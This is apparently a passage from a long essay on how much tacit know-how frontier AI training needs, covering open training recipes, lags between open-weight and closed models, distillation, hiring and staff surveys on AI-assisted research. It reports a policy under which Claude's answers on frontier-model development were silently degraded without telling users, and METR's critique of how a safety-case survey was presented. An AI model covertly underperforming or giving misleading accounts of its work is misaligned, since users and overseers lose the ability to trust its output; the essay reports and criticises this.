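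OPT's copied learning rates differed widely from what scaling by width would have given. Its smallest model had a width of 768 and a peak learning rate of 0.0006, and its largest had a width of 12,288 and a peak rate of 0.00012, so the rate fell only fivefold as the width rose sixteenfold. Scaling the smallest model's rate by one over width would have given 0.0000375 for the largest, less than a third of the rate the team used. The team then had to lower the rate during training to keep the largest model stable. This doesn't prove that μP would have prevented the trouble, because the larger models also differed in depth and batch size, and μP changes more than the learning rate of the hidden layers.

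The one-over-width rule leaves out a lot. Under μP, the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, keeps the same learning rate at every width, and the output layer and initial weights have their own rules. The argument from width doesn't determine how the rate should change with the model's depth, the batch size or the amount of data. Engineers still have to choose the small model and search for its best rate, which is where the 0.01 comes from. The rule also doesn't cover how to respond to a spike at step 80,000.

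They also have to decide whether to use μP. Marin's team tried it in scaling experiments and concluded that it was "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". This was a practical judgment about one project's needs and isn't evidence against the mathematics.

Marin later published Delphi, a broader recipe that gives the settings for a model of any size based on the available computing power. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes how the team used smaller models to forecast the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast, published in advance, was accurate to within 0.2 percent and took 1/300 of the computing used for the run. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported another advance forecast, of a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The finished model's loss was lower.

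These forecasts are better evidence than any playbook that know-how has been successfully written down, because the team could have been publicly wrong. They suggest that teams can now choose many of the settings for a large run by following written rules. The forecasts don't cover everything that can go wrong, and a team can predict a model's loss accurately without having chosen the best data or architecture for it.

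### What open recipes still leave out

The most obvious omission is the data mixture, the proportions in which developers combine their sources of text. Wolfe points out in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that most models described as open come with only their weights and sometimes a report. Marin published its mixture to a hundredth of a percent, including 2.27 percent from one collection of computer code. Its staff noted, however, that they did not know the details for Qwen or Gemma, the open-weight models from Alibaba and Google. Alibaba and Google must have those proportions on file, so this knowledge is secret rather than tacit.

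The reasons behind a data mixture are harder to classify. For the final phase of training, Marin's team weighted most of the added sources by size, but gave one collection of instruction examples ten times the share its size would have given it. The team's only explanation in its retrospective is that it had done the same for the smaller model. The factor of ten may have come from an experiment or from a hunch.

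Most failed experiments are undocumented. Writing them up takes time, and researchers get little credit for it. A company may also want to keep them secret, because a list of dead ends would save a rival a lot of computing. Meta said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that research and experimentation can take ten times as much computing as training the final model.

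A published failure may still be hard to interpret. Marin's engineers dropped an alternative optimizer, for example, but even a reader with the full record has to judge whether the optimizer itself or its settings were unsuitable.

Reasons for stopping are the most likely to be tacit. In their working log on the spikes, Marin's team wrote that they could have tried other things, but that "it was time to take drastic action". They did not explain how they knew. They may have sensed from experience that further patches would fail, or they may have been worried about wasting computing time. If a colleague had asked that afternoon, the team might have given a good explanation, in which case the reason was undocumented rather than tacit. Readers can't tell from the log alone, because a gap looks the same whether the writer was busy, keeping a secret or unable to explain.

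Some of the most valuable omissions from published recipes are probably compute multipliers, which are changes in method that produce an equally good model with less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes an unpublished recipe that the company says is more than ten times as efficient as those behind leading open-weight models. Magic's engineers could presumably write down most of this recipe, and may already have done so internally.

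### Whether the judgement was necessary

Logs like these show that engineers used judgement, but not that progress would have stopped without it. Meta's engineers chose restart points by studying charts, while the K2 Team later wrote a program that made most such choices. A simple rule might have delayed Meta by a few days or ruined the run. Nobody trained OPT-175B again using such a rule, so there is no way to know. Researchers can test the question more directly by giving a written record to people or agents who were not involved and seeing whether they can get the same result.

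Training runs do seem to need less attention than they used to. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a run that one person kept going on most days. Good software probably handled some of the work that had occupied Meta's engineers, although the two teams used different hardware and trained models of very different sizes. But the Marin run also had to be rescued at step 80,000, and a few decisions about how to rescue a run could matter more than months of routine monitoring.

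There are also few logs to study. *ML Engineering* (2024), a collection of resources open to additions from readers, listed one public logbook from 2021 and three from 2022. Teams have more reason to publish a log when the run produces a model worth releasing, so the sample probably contains too few cases in which experienced people made a wrong decision that caused the run to fail.

Open projects may also differ from frontier labs. Meta's team relied on debate partly because it could not run more experiments. A lab with more computing power can test questions that a smaller team has to argue about. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an attempt to make development systematic by building a "hill-climbing machine", with a framework for making pretraining decisions from trials at different scales. If other labs work this way, they depend less on individual judgement than the open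 logs suggest.

Marin's staff write for strangers who want to learn from them, while engineers at a closed lab write mainly for colleagues, who can ask them about anything missing. A lab could run much better experiments than Marin and still keep a worse record of why its engineers made their decisions.

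## How quickly rival labs catch up

The time r

ival labs take to match a new model is indirect evidence of how easily know-how spreads. If the know-how behind frontier models were scarce and hard to transfer, a lab without it should stay behind even with enough computing power, like the physicists who tried to build a TEA laser from papers alone.

Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use but not download, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is also largely a gap between China and the United States.

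### The measured gap

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December, counts how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. At its launch in October, the Kimi model scored 55 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

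The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026 and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rose to six when the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

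Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 (150, released eight months before) and below Gemini 3 Pro (about 153.5, released five months before). But the margin of error on Kimi's score ran from about 148 to 159, so under the looser rule it could count as matching even newer models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from exam marking. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

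chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI's staff find the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then convert ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, put that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

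CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind, but the gap was only about two months on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. On a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent and the model it was compared with scored 81 percent. On a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, which covers 17 tests, also puts the gap at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

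Results also vary by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with a closed model from December 2025. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb calculated that the same model was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. An earlier estimate, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, gave an average lag of three months for the period up to October 2025.

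| Estimate made | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best available, on average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best available, on average | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6–7 months | Barry |
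| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

These figures probably understate the gap somewhat, because closed labs don't always release their strongest models. Still, a lag of three to eight months is short compared with the years that later nuclear weapons programmes needed.

### Computing power and multipliers

Follower labs are also keeping up despite using much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

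Anthropic gave investors a simple way to compare labs that differ in both chips and methods when it began preparing to sell shares in November 2026. Willison (2026) transcribed the video. Anthropic tracks its effective compute, which is its physical computing capacity multiplied by every compute multiplier it has found:

effective compute = physical compute × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ

Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute to train. With a multiplier of 4, Anthropic can train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train one that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers compound, so a second multiplier of 2 would cut the 25 units to 12.5.

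Two improvements may remove the same waste, in which case multiplying their effects together overstates the total saving. Epoch AI also notes that some innovations, including the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, save proportionally more in larger training runs. A small lab that copies such an innovation therefore gains less from it than the large lab that invented it.

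The formula shows why the short lag needs explaining. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold every year, to take an illustrative figure, a rival four months behind has a little under half as much. If that rival has only a tenth of the leader's physical compute, its multipliers must together be more than four times as large as the leader's. It would be odd for a lab without the leader's know-how to manage that.

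Part of the answer may be that a company's total spending is a poor guide to its spending on any one model, since much of it goes to experiments and serving customers. Another part may be that followers train on the leader's outputs, which works like a multiplier but doesn't require knowing the leader's methods.

Anthropic told investors that its multipliers give it an advantage that is "hard to replicate". A company selling shares has an obvious reason to say this, and the transcript has no explanation of what makes copying hard. Some multipliers are presumably trade secrets, such as formulas or settings, that a rival could use as soon as it learned them. But Anthropic also stressed how fast it discovers new multipliers. That speed depends on researchers' taste and on having enough chips to test their ideas, and the video doesn't show how much each contributes.

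### Two and a half months of foresight

Buck Shlegeris, who studies AI safety from outside the frontier labs, compares insider and outsider knowledge in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* His median guess is that the private information he would get by working at such a company would be as useful as knowing now everything he would know as an outsider 2.5 months later. Lab employees he asked informally gave a similar median.

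He counts only information that helps him make AI go well, and he ranks three types. The most valuable is about safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning. Advance knowledge of what new models can do comes second. It used to matter more because companies waited longer to release models. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. He puts new algorithms and architectures last, partly because he thinks no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1 has been important for understanding alignment.

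The estimate therefore doesn't contradict what Anthropic told its investors. A method that cuts the cost of training by three quarters could be worth billions of dollars even if a safety researcher would learn almost nothing from it. Shlegeris also hears rumours and talks to lab staff all the time, so he would learn less from a job inside a lab than most people would. And he is estimating the value of information, not of the skill needed to use it. Somebody who could read a lab's internal reports 2.5 months early might still be unable to fix a failing training run.

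His estimate also depends partly on the catch-up times. He doubts that labs have much "secret sauce" in part because open-weight models are not far behind. He adds in a note that the developers of these models probably relied heavily on distillation, so the gap between models understates the gap between methods.

He expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and perhaps grow later. A company that pulled well ahead by using AI in its own research would be under less pressure to release its models, and gossip might stop. Two months could also bring much more progress by then than they do now.

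### Four channels

Followers can catch up by reading what others publish, hiring, using distillation, or working out advances themselves. Epoch AI points out that none of these closes a gap unless it helps the follower more than the leader. For example, if both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold difference in computing power stays tenfold.

Publication probably helps frontier labs and their followers about equally. DeepSeek published two methods, MLA and GRPO, that make attention and reinforcement learning more efficient, and any American lab could adopt them. Anyone can also use the recipes that open projects such as Marin publish. Frontier labs publish less about their own methods, so the published methods available to followers tend to come from other followers.

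Hiring brings in whatever a researcher knows, including things nobody could have put in a paper. Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more in 2025, as Kahn and Goldman recount in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (2026). Meta also hired founders away from two young companies, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. In January 2026 three members of Thinking Machines' founding team went back to OpenAI. That summer Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days after he announced the move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic.

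According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most coveted researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other sought-after scientists, in addition to the technical knowledge in papers or code. The first two are close to research taste and tacit skill. But this is a reporter's summary of what labs want, and we can't tell from a high price how much of the money is for tacit knowledge. Some of it pays for the recruits who will follow, and some perhaps for the damage to a competitor. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI saw a chance to hurt Thinking Machines' fundraising.

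Meta's results are consistent with the idea that hired researchers bring useful know-how. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, about a point below a model OpenAI had released a month earlier. Meta also had vast computing power and many other experienced engineers, so nobody can say how much the new hires contributed.

Hiring is a weaker explanation for Chinese labs' progress. Kahn and Goldman write that these labs aren't competing for the same pool of talent, and Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. So Moonshot and DeepSeek probably got within months of the frontier without the sort of personal contact that every successful TEA laser group needed.

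When researchers leave for a rival, their old lab may lose more than the rival gains. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* notes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together for a long time. If some know-how belongs to a team, as Collins's collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, then a company that hires one member gets only part of it, and the remaining team may also work less well.

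The same article reports that Apple, where more than 400 current OpenAI employees used to work, was suing OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Apple alleged that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. The allegation concerns trade secrets that a candidate could reveal in an interview, rather than tacit skill.

**Distillation**, training one model on the outputs of another, favours labs that are behind, because they can learn from a better model than their own. DeepSeek trained smaller models on outputs from its reasoning model R1. On a mathematics competition test, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, against 79.8 percent for R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and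 by one estimate MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Evidence on how much computing distillation saves is patchy, but Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold computing gap severalfold without closing it.

Distilled models may also be weaker than their scores suggest. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did so well on general tests that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested the American lead had collapsed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, then found it significantly below the newest frontier models at offensive cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason. That is plausible, because a lab can distil only what the other company's model will produce, and American companies restrict help with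 cyberattacks.

A lab that distils another lab's model acquires abilities without learning how the original developers produced them. It still has to build its own reinforcement learning systems if it wants a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

**Independent rediscovery** is easier once someone has shown that it can be done. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months before releasing it in September 2024. Within months of the release, several labs produced their own reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little public information was available.

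Labs sometimes find the same result without a hint from a rival. According to Shlegeris, people at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them. Experienced researchers with similar tools and problems seem to reach some of the same answers, although gossip could also explain part of the overlap.

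### Why the gap is ambiguous

A short gap could mean that building frontier models takes little tacit knowledge. With enough time and chips, followers could then read the papers and work out the withheld settings by experiment. It could also mean that the work takes a lot of tacit knowledge, but that this knowledge spreads quickly because researchers change employers every year or two and anyone can pay to query a rival's model. Or followers might develop the tacit knowledge themselves through practice. A four-month lag for the best open-weight model would be consistent with all three explanations.

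Training time makes the lag even harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that a rival lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's entire lag was about that long, so either Moonshot learned what it needed almost at once, or it was already developing similar methods before it saw the closed model. The second seems more likely.

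MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need from competitors. But they might be searching for settings that a competitor has written down, or they might be learning things that no one has written down.

One way to separate the effects of distillation from those of engineers' know-how would be to cut off a lab's access to its rivals' outputs. If the lab then fell far behind, its earlier scores had depended more on distillation than on know-how. Something like this may be happening now. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could slip up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But because the two pressures have come at the same time, their effects are hard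 to separate, and a shortage of chips would widen the gap whatever the engineers know.

### When the know-how is in a model

A lab whose model acquires research know-how can copy the model and sell access to the copies by the hour, while keeping the original. Anthropic told investors that its model Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, whereas adding a new type of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. A customer with access to such a model could buy some of this engineering skill without hiring anyone.

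A model's owner can also refuse to sell the model's help with AI development. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, disclosed that the company had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development. The passage, which Willison quotes, gives examples such as building pretraining pipelines, building systems that spread training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic said that recent models could accelerate their own development and that it wanted to avoid speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms of service. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

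Customers would not have known when the limits applied. Claude visibly hands dangerous requests in biology or cybersecurity to another model, but for these limits Anthropic planned to alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or lightly retrain it, so that the answers got worse. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies. If a researcher had tested whether Claude could do AI research, a poor result might have reflected the limits rather than the model's ability.

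The AI researcher Jeremy Howard criticized the policy on different grounds. He argued that if the aim was to slow down AI that improves itself, the leading lab should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, because the frontier would then stop advancing. Anthropic was doing the reverse, which he said would let the frontier advance and concentrate power in the lab that was already ahead. Howard did not want a slowdown himself. Anthropic walked back the policy after widespread anger among researchers.

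Even a policy that survived the protest might not have held rivals back for long. If open-weight models reach the same research ability three to eight months later, any lab can download one, and nobody can withdraw it. The measured gaps are only a rough guide, since most of the tests used to estimate them don't involve doing AI research.

A lead of a few months could matter more if the leader used it to pull further ahead. Epoch AI expects labs that can run more of the best models to eventually speed up their own research enough to widen the gap, even if their share of the chips stays the same. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), by the researcher Nathan Lambert, identifies training models continuously on user feedback as a second possible source of advantage. Closed labs with many customers have far more of that feedback than anyone else, and their rivals can't get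 it by reading papers or hiring a few engineers.

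## What researchers say in interviews and surveys

Catch-up times don't establish how much unwritten skill goes into a frontier model, and the people who build the models are better placed than outsiders to know. Several groups have interviewed them about which parts of their work will be hard to automate, and Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about how much AI already helps them.

### Having ideas and carrying them out

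Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left them, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Eleven named computing power as a limit on automating AI research, and five named data. Fifteen also distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for machines. Some called the missing ability creativity, and others called it research taste.

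Two of the researchers thought that machines could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to judge ideas. If that is right, tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because experts have less skill to copy than people assume.

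Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvements, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. One lab researcher thought the important threshold was a model's ability to evaluate and rank its own answers, which models had only recently begun to do. One student doubted that anyone could recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and described much of it as a huge search through hyperparameters and other settings. Such a search needs little taste if each trial takes little compute. These researchers seem to disagree about what AI research consists of as well as what machines can do.

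The split between labs and universities doesn't show who is right. Participants pointed out that believers in rapid progress tend to join labs and that labs have investors to impress, while academics risk looking like cranks if they talk about self-improving AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many found through papers and workshops on related subjects or personal contacts, so the 25 who agreed had probably thought about the question more than most.

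Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports earlier interviews about how much a lab would gain from having far more good judgement. In March 2024, when agents could do little of this work, five current or former staff of leading AI companies imagined that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee, with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, but the researchers guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

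The researchers disagreed about how much the copies would gain by designing better experiments. Two put the gain at 10 to 15 percent. Two others expected experiments to finish at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. One researcher said choosing experiments is a crucial skill, but many people are already good at it and noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case choosing well would matter a great deal. One also suggested that the copies could keep a log of every experiment, including why they ran it and what they learned, a record that open recipes mostly lack.

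The thought experiment gave the copies human taste from the start, so the answers have no bearing on whether machines can acquire it.

### If taste is the bottleneck

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society together for a closed workshop in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe several ways participants thought automation might go. In one of them, AI takes over coding and running experiments but not devising new research programmes, and the remaining human work limits the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

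overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of project time spent on work AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes that work. Suppose coding and running experiments take 80 percent of a project's time and agents do them ten times as fast. The whole project then goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if agents did that work instantly, the project could go only five times as fast, because people would still take as long to do the other 20 percent. The speedup could be greater if people can spend less time choosing experiments when each one is cheap to run, but many experiments at a frontier lab are not.

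Other participants expected AI to learn the remaining tasks too, so that progress would keep accelerating. In another scenario, people remain central because each advance creates a need for a new contribution that machines can't yet make. The workshop also discussed "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or involve other people. Unwritten knowledge should matter most in these tasks, but existing tests of AI contain few of them because they are hard to score.

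Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the argument soon. When agents take over another task, people who expect fast progress see the start of a trend, while sceptics reply that the easy tasks were bound to be automated first. When agents fail at a task, the first group can blame poor software tools. The workshop recommended collecting researchers' impressions, among other indicators, but warned that they are sometimes misleading.

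### What Anthropic's staff say about their work

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and that it made them 50 percent more productive, up from 20 percent. They also estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

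Employees tended to give models tasks that were boring or easy to check. They kept high-level design and decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation, although many said this boundary kept moving as models improved.

One engineer described a "cold start problem" in which Claude lacks "a lot of intrinsic information that I just have" about the team's code. The engineer could have tried to put it all in a prompt, but found it quicker to do the job personally. This fits the economists' view that people leave knowledge unwritten when writing it down takes more effort than it saves. A security engineer gave an example closer to tacit judgement. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer, and seeing the problem took experience.

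Some staff worried that they were learning less. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, but learns how the whole system works along the way. Claude often goes straight to the fault, so an engineer who uses it can miss that learning. A senior engineer was comfortable using Claude because years of doing things "the hard way" had taught them what a right answer looks like, but thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to learn the same thing.

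Many employees had also started taking their questions to Claude first. One said that 80 to 90 percent of theirs went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. The physicists who visited a working laser learned things that their hosts hadn't known to mention. Junior engineers who ask only Claude may miss such things, because senior colleagues have fewer chances to pass them on by accident.

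### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic uses the phrase "paradox of supervision" for the worry that overseeing Claude takes the coding skills people may lose by relying on it. One employee worried less about being able to do the work alone than about being able to use AI safely for work that mattered.

Other employees were relaxed about this. One admitted to losing skill as a software engineer but said that "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". Another thought that worrying about getting rusty made sense only if coding someday went back to how it was. But supervisors may need the skill even if nobody writes code by hand again, since they have to recognise bad solutions that agents propose.

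Engineers have given up low-level skills before. One interviewee noted that most of them lost a deep understanding of how computers manage memory when they moved to higher-level programming languages. That loss was acceptable partly because compilers, which translate those languages for the machine, follow fixed rules and produce output that rarely needs checking. Agents' work does need checking, and according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company was producing so much code by mid-2026 that human review had become a bottleneck.

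Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task without Claude to maintain their skills, even when they know Claude could do it. The interviews can't show whether this is enough, or how many of their colleagues have already lost skills they need.

### Four times the output

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that with Mythos Preview, then a new Claude model, they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, to exclude work that was worth doing only because AI made it easy.

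Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the fourfold gain reported by staff would mean. On a straightforward reading, the model was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. If that were true, the essay's author would expect AI advances much sooner. Anthropic expected the real gain to be somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It also still thought people had the advantage in research taste and judgement, as its staff had said the summer before.

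In both surveys, employees judged their employer's product. The 2025 responses were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledged that staff might have exaggerated Claude's benefits. About half the answers came from people who replied to an open invitation, so employees with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

### Sixteen answers in a safety case

In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic also used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company relied mainly on this survey of 16 employees because earlier tests had become too easy for the model. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

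METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected in its May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest answer on offer was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the probability was 45 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero. A heading above the question may also have steered people by referring to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in that period.

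Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but thought that following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

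Answers to the same survey's question about productivity ranged from a 30 percent gain to a 700 percent gain, as quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With only 16 people, a few extreme answers can change the average a lot.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also questioned the threshold, because AI could still advance dangerously fast if agents did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Even if a lab is right that its model lacks taste, that may therefore be little reassurance.

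### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's doubts about such surveys came largely from an experiment it had run in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. The researchers measured

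effect of AI = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Experts in machine learning and economics had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One developer explained that a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case involving compatibility with older versions. The model didn't have this information, and the developer said such things were very hard to give it as context.

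A comment next to the line could have told the model about that case, so the knowledge could be written down but hadn't been. But there may have been thousands of other cases, and a developer might not think of one until the model broke something. The evidence for this explanation is what the developers said, since the experiment didn't vary how much the model knew about a project. AI slowed people down more on the kinds of task they knew best, but that could be because they were already fast at those tasks.

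The 19 percent slowdown is probably out of date, because the tools have since improved. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and METR considered both unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates.

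In a later survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in a tenth of the time but gain little if the project hardly needed one. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. If Anthropic's staff were thinking about speed when they answered the March poll, their fourfold estimate may overstate how much AI helped the company's research.

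METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) instead used its staff's logged sessions with a coding agent. The estimated time savings for seven staff members ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treated as an upper limit on the real gain.

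### What people can notice about themselves

Self-reports are more useful for locating the limits of automation than for measuring its effects. An engineer who watches an agent fail every day learns which tasks it fails at, but to measure the time it saves, the engineer has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Anthropic's staff and the open-source developers were asked different questions, but both groups said that agents lacked context their colleagues took for granted. Lab researchers and academics who disagreed about almost everything else often agreed that choosing what to do would be harder to automate than doing it.

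The agreement about taste deserves some caution, because "research taste" is a fashionable phrase and people who use it may be repeating one another. Like the weapons designers who opposed a test ban, they also have a motive to believe in it, since it is the part of their job that machines have not taken. And if part of their skill is tacit, they can't describe that part to an interviewer, even if they can say that taste matters.

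People are probably worst at noticing what they have lost. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI had affected tasks they had just finished. Anthropic's engineers were judging a gradual change in their own abilities, with no record of how well they would have done without AI. They may notice when they have to look up a command they used to remember, but not when they miss a fault they would once have caught. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* felt the loss only on days when everything broke: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

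Measuring how much skill people have lost requires testing them without AI, and METR's difficulty recruiting developers suggests that fewer and fewer will volunteer.

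## Tests of whether agents can recover what papers leave out

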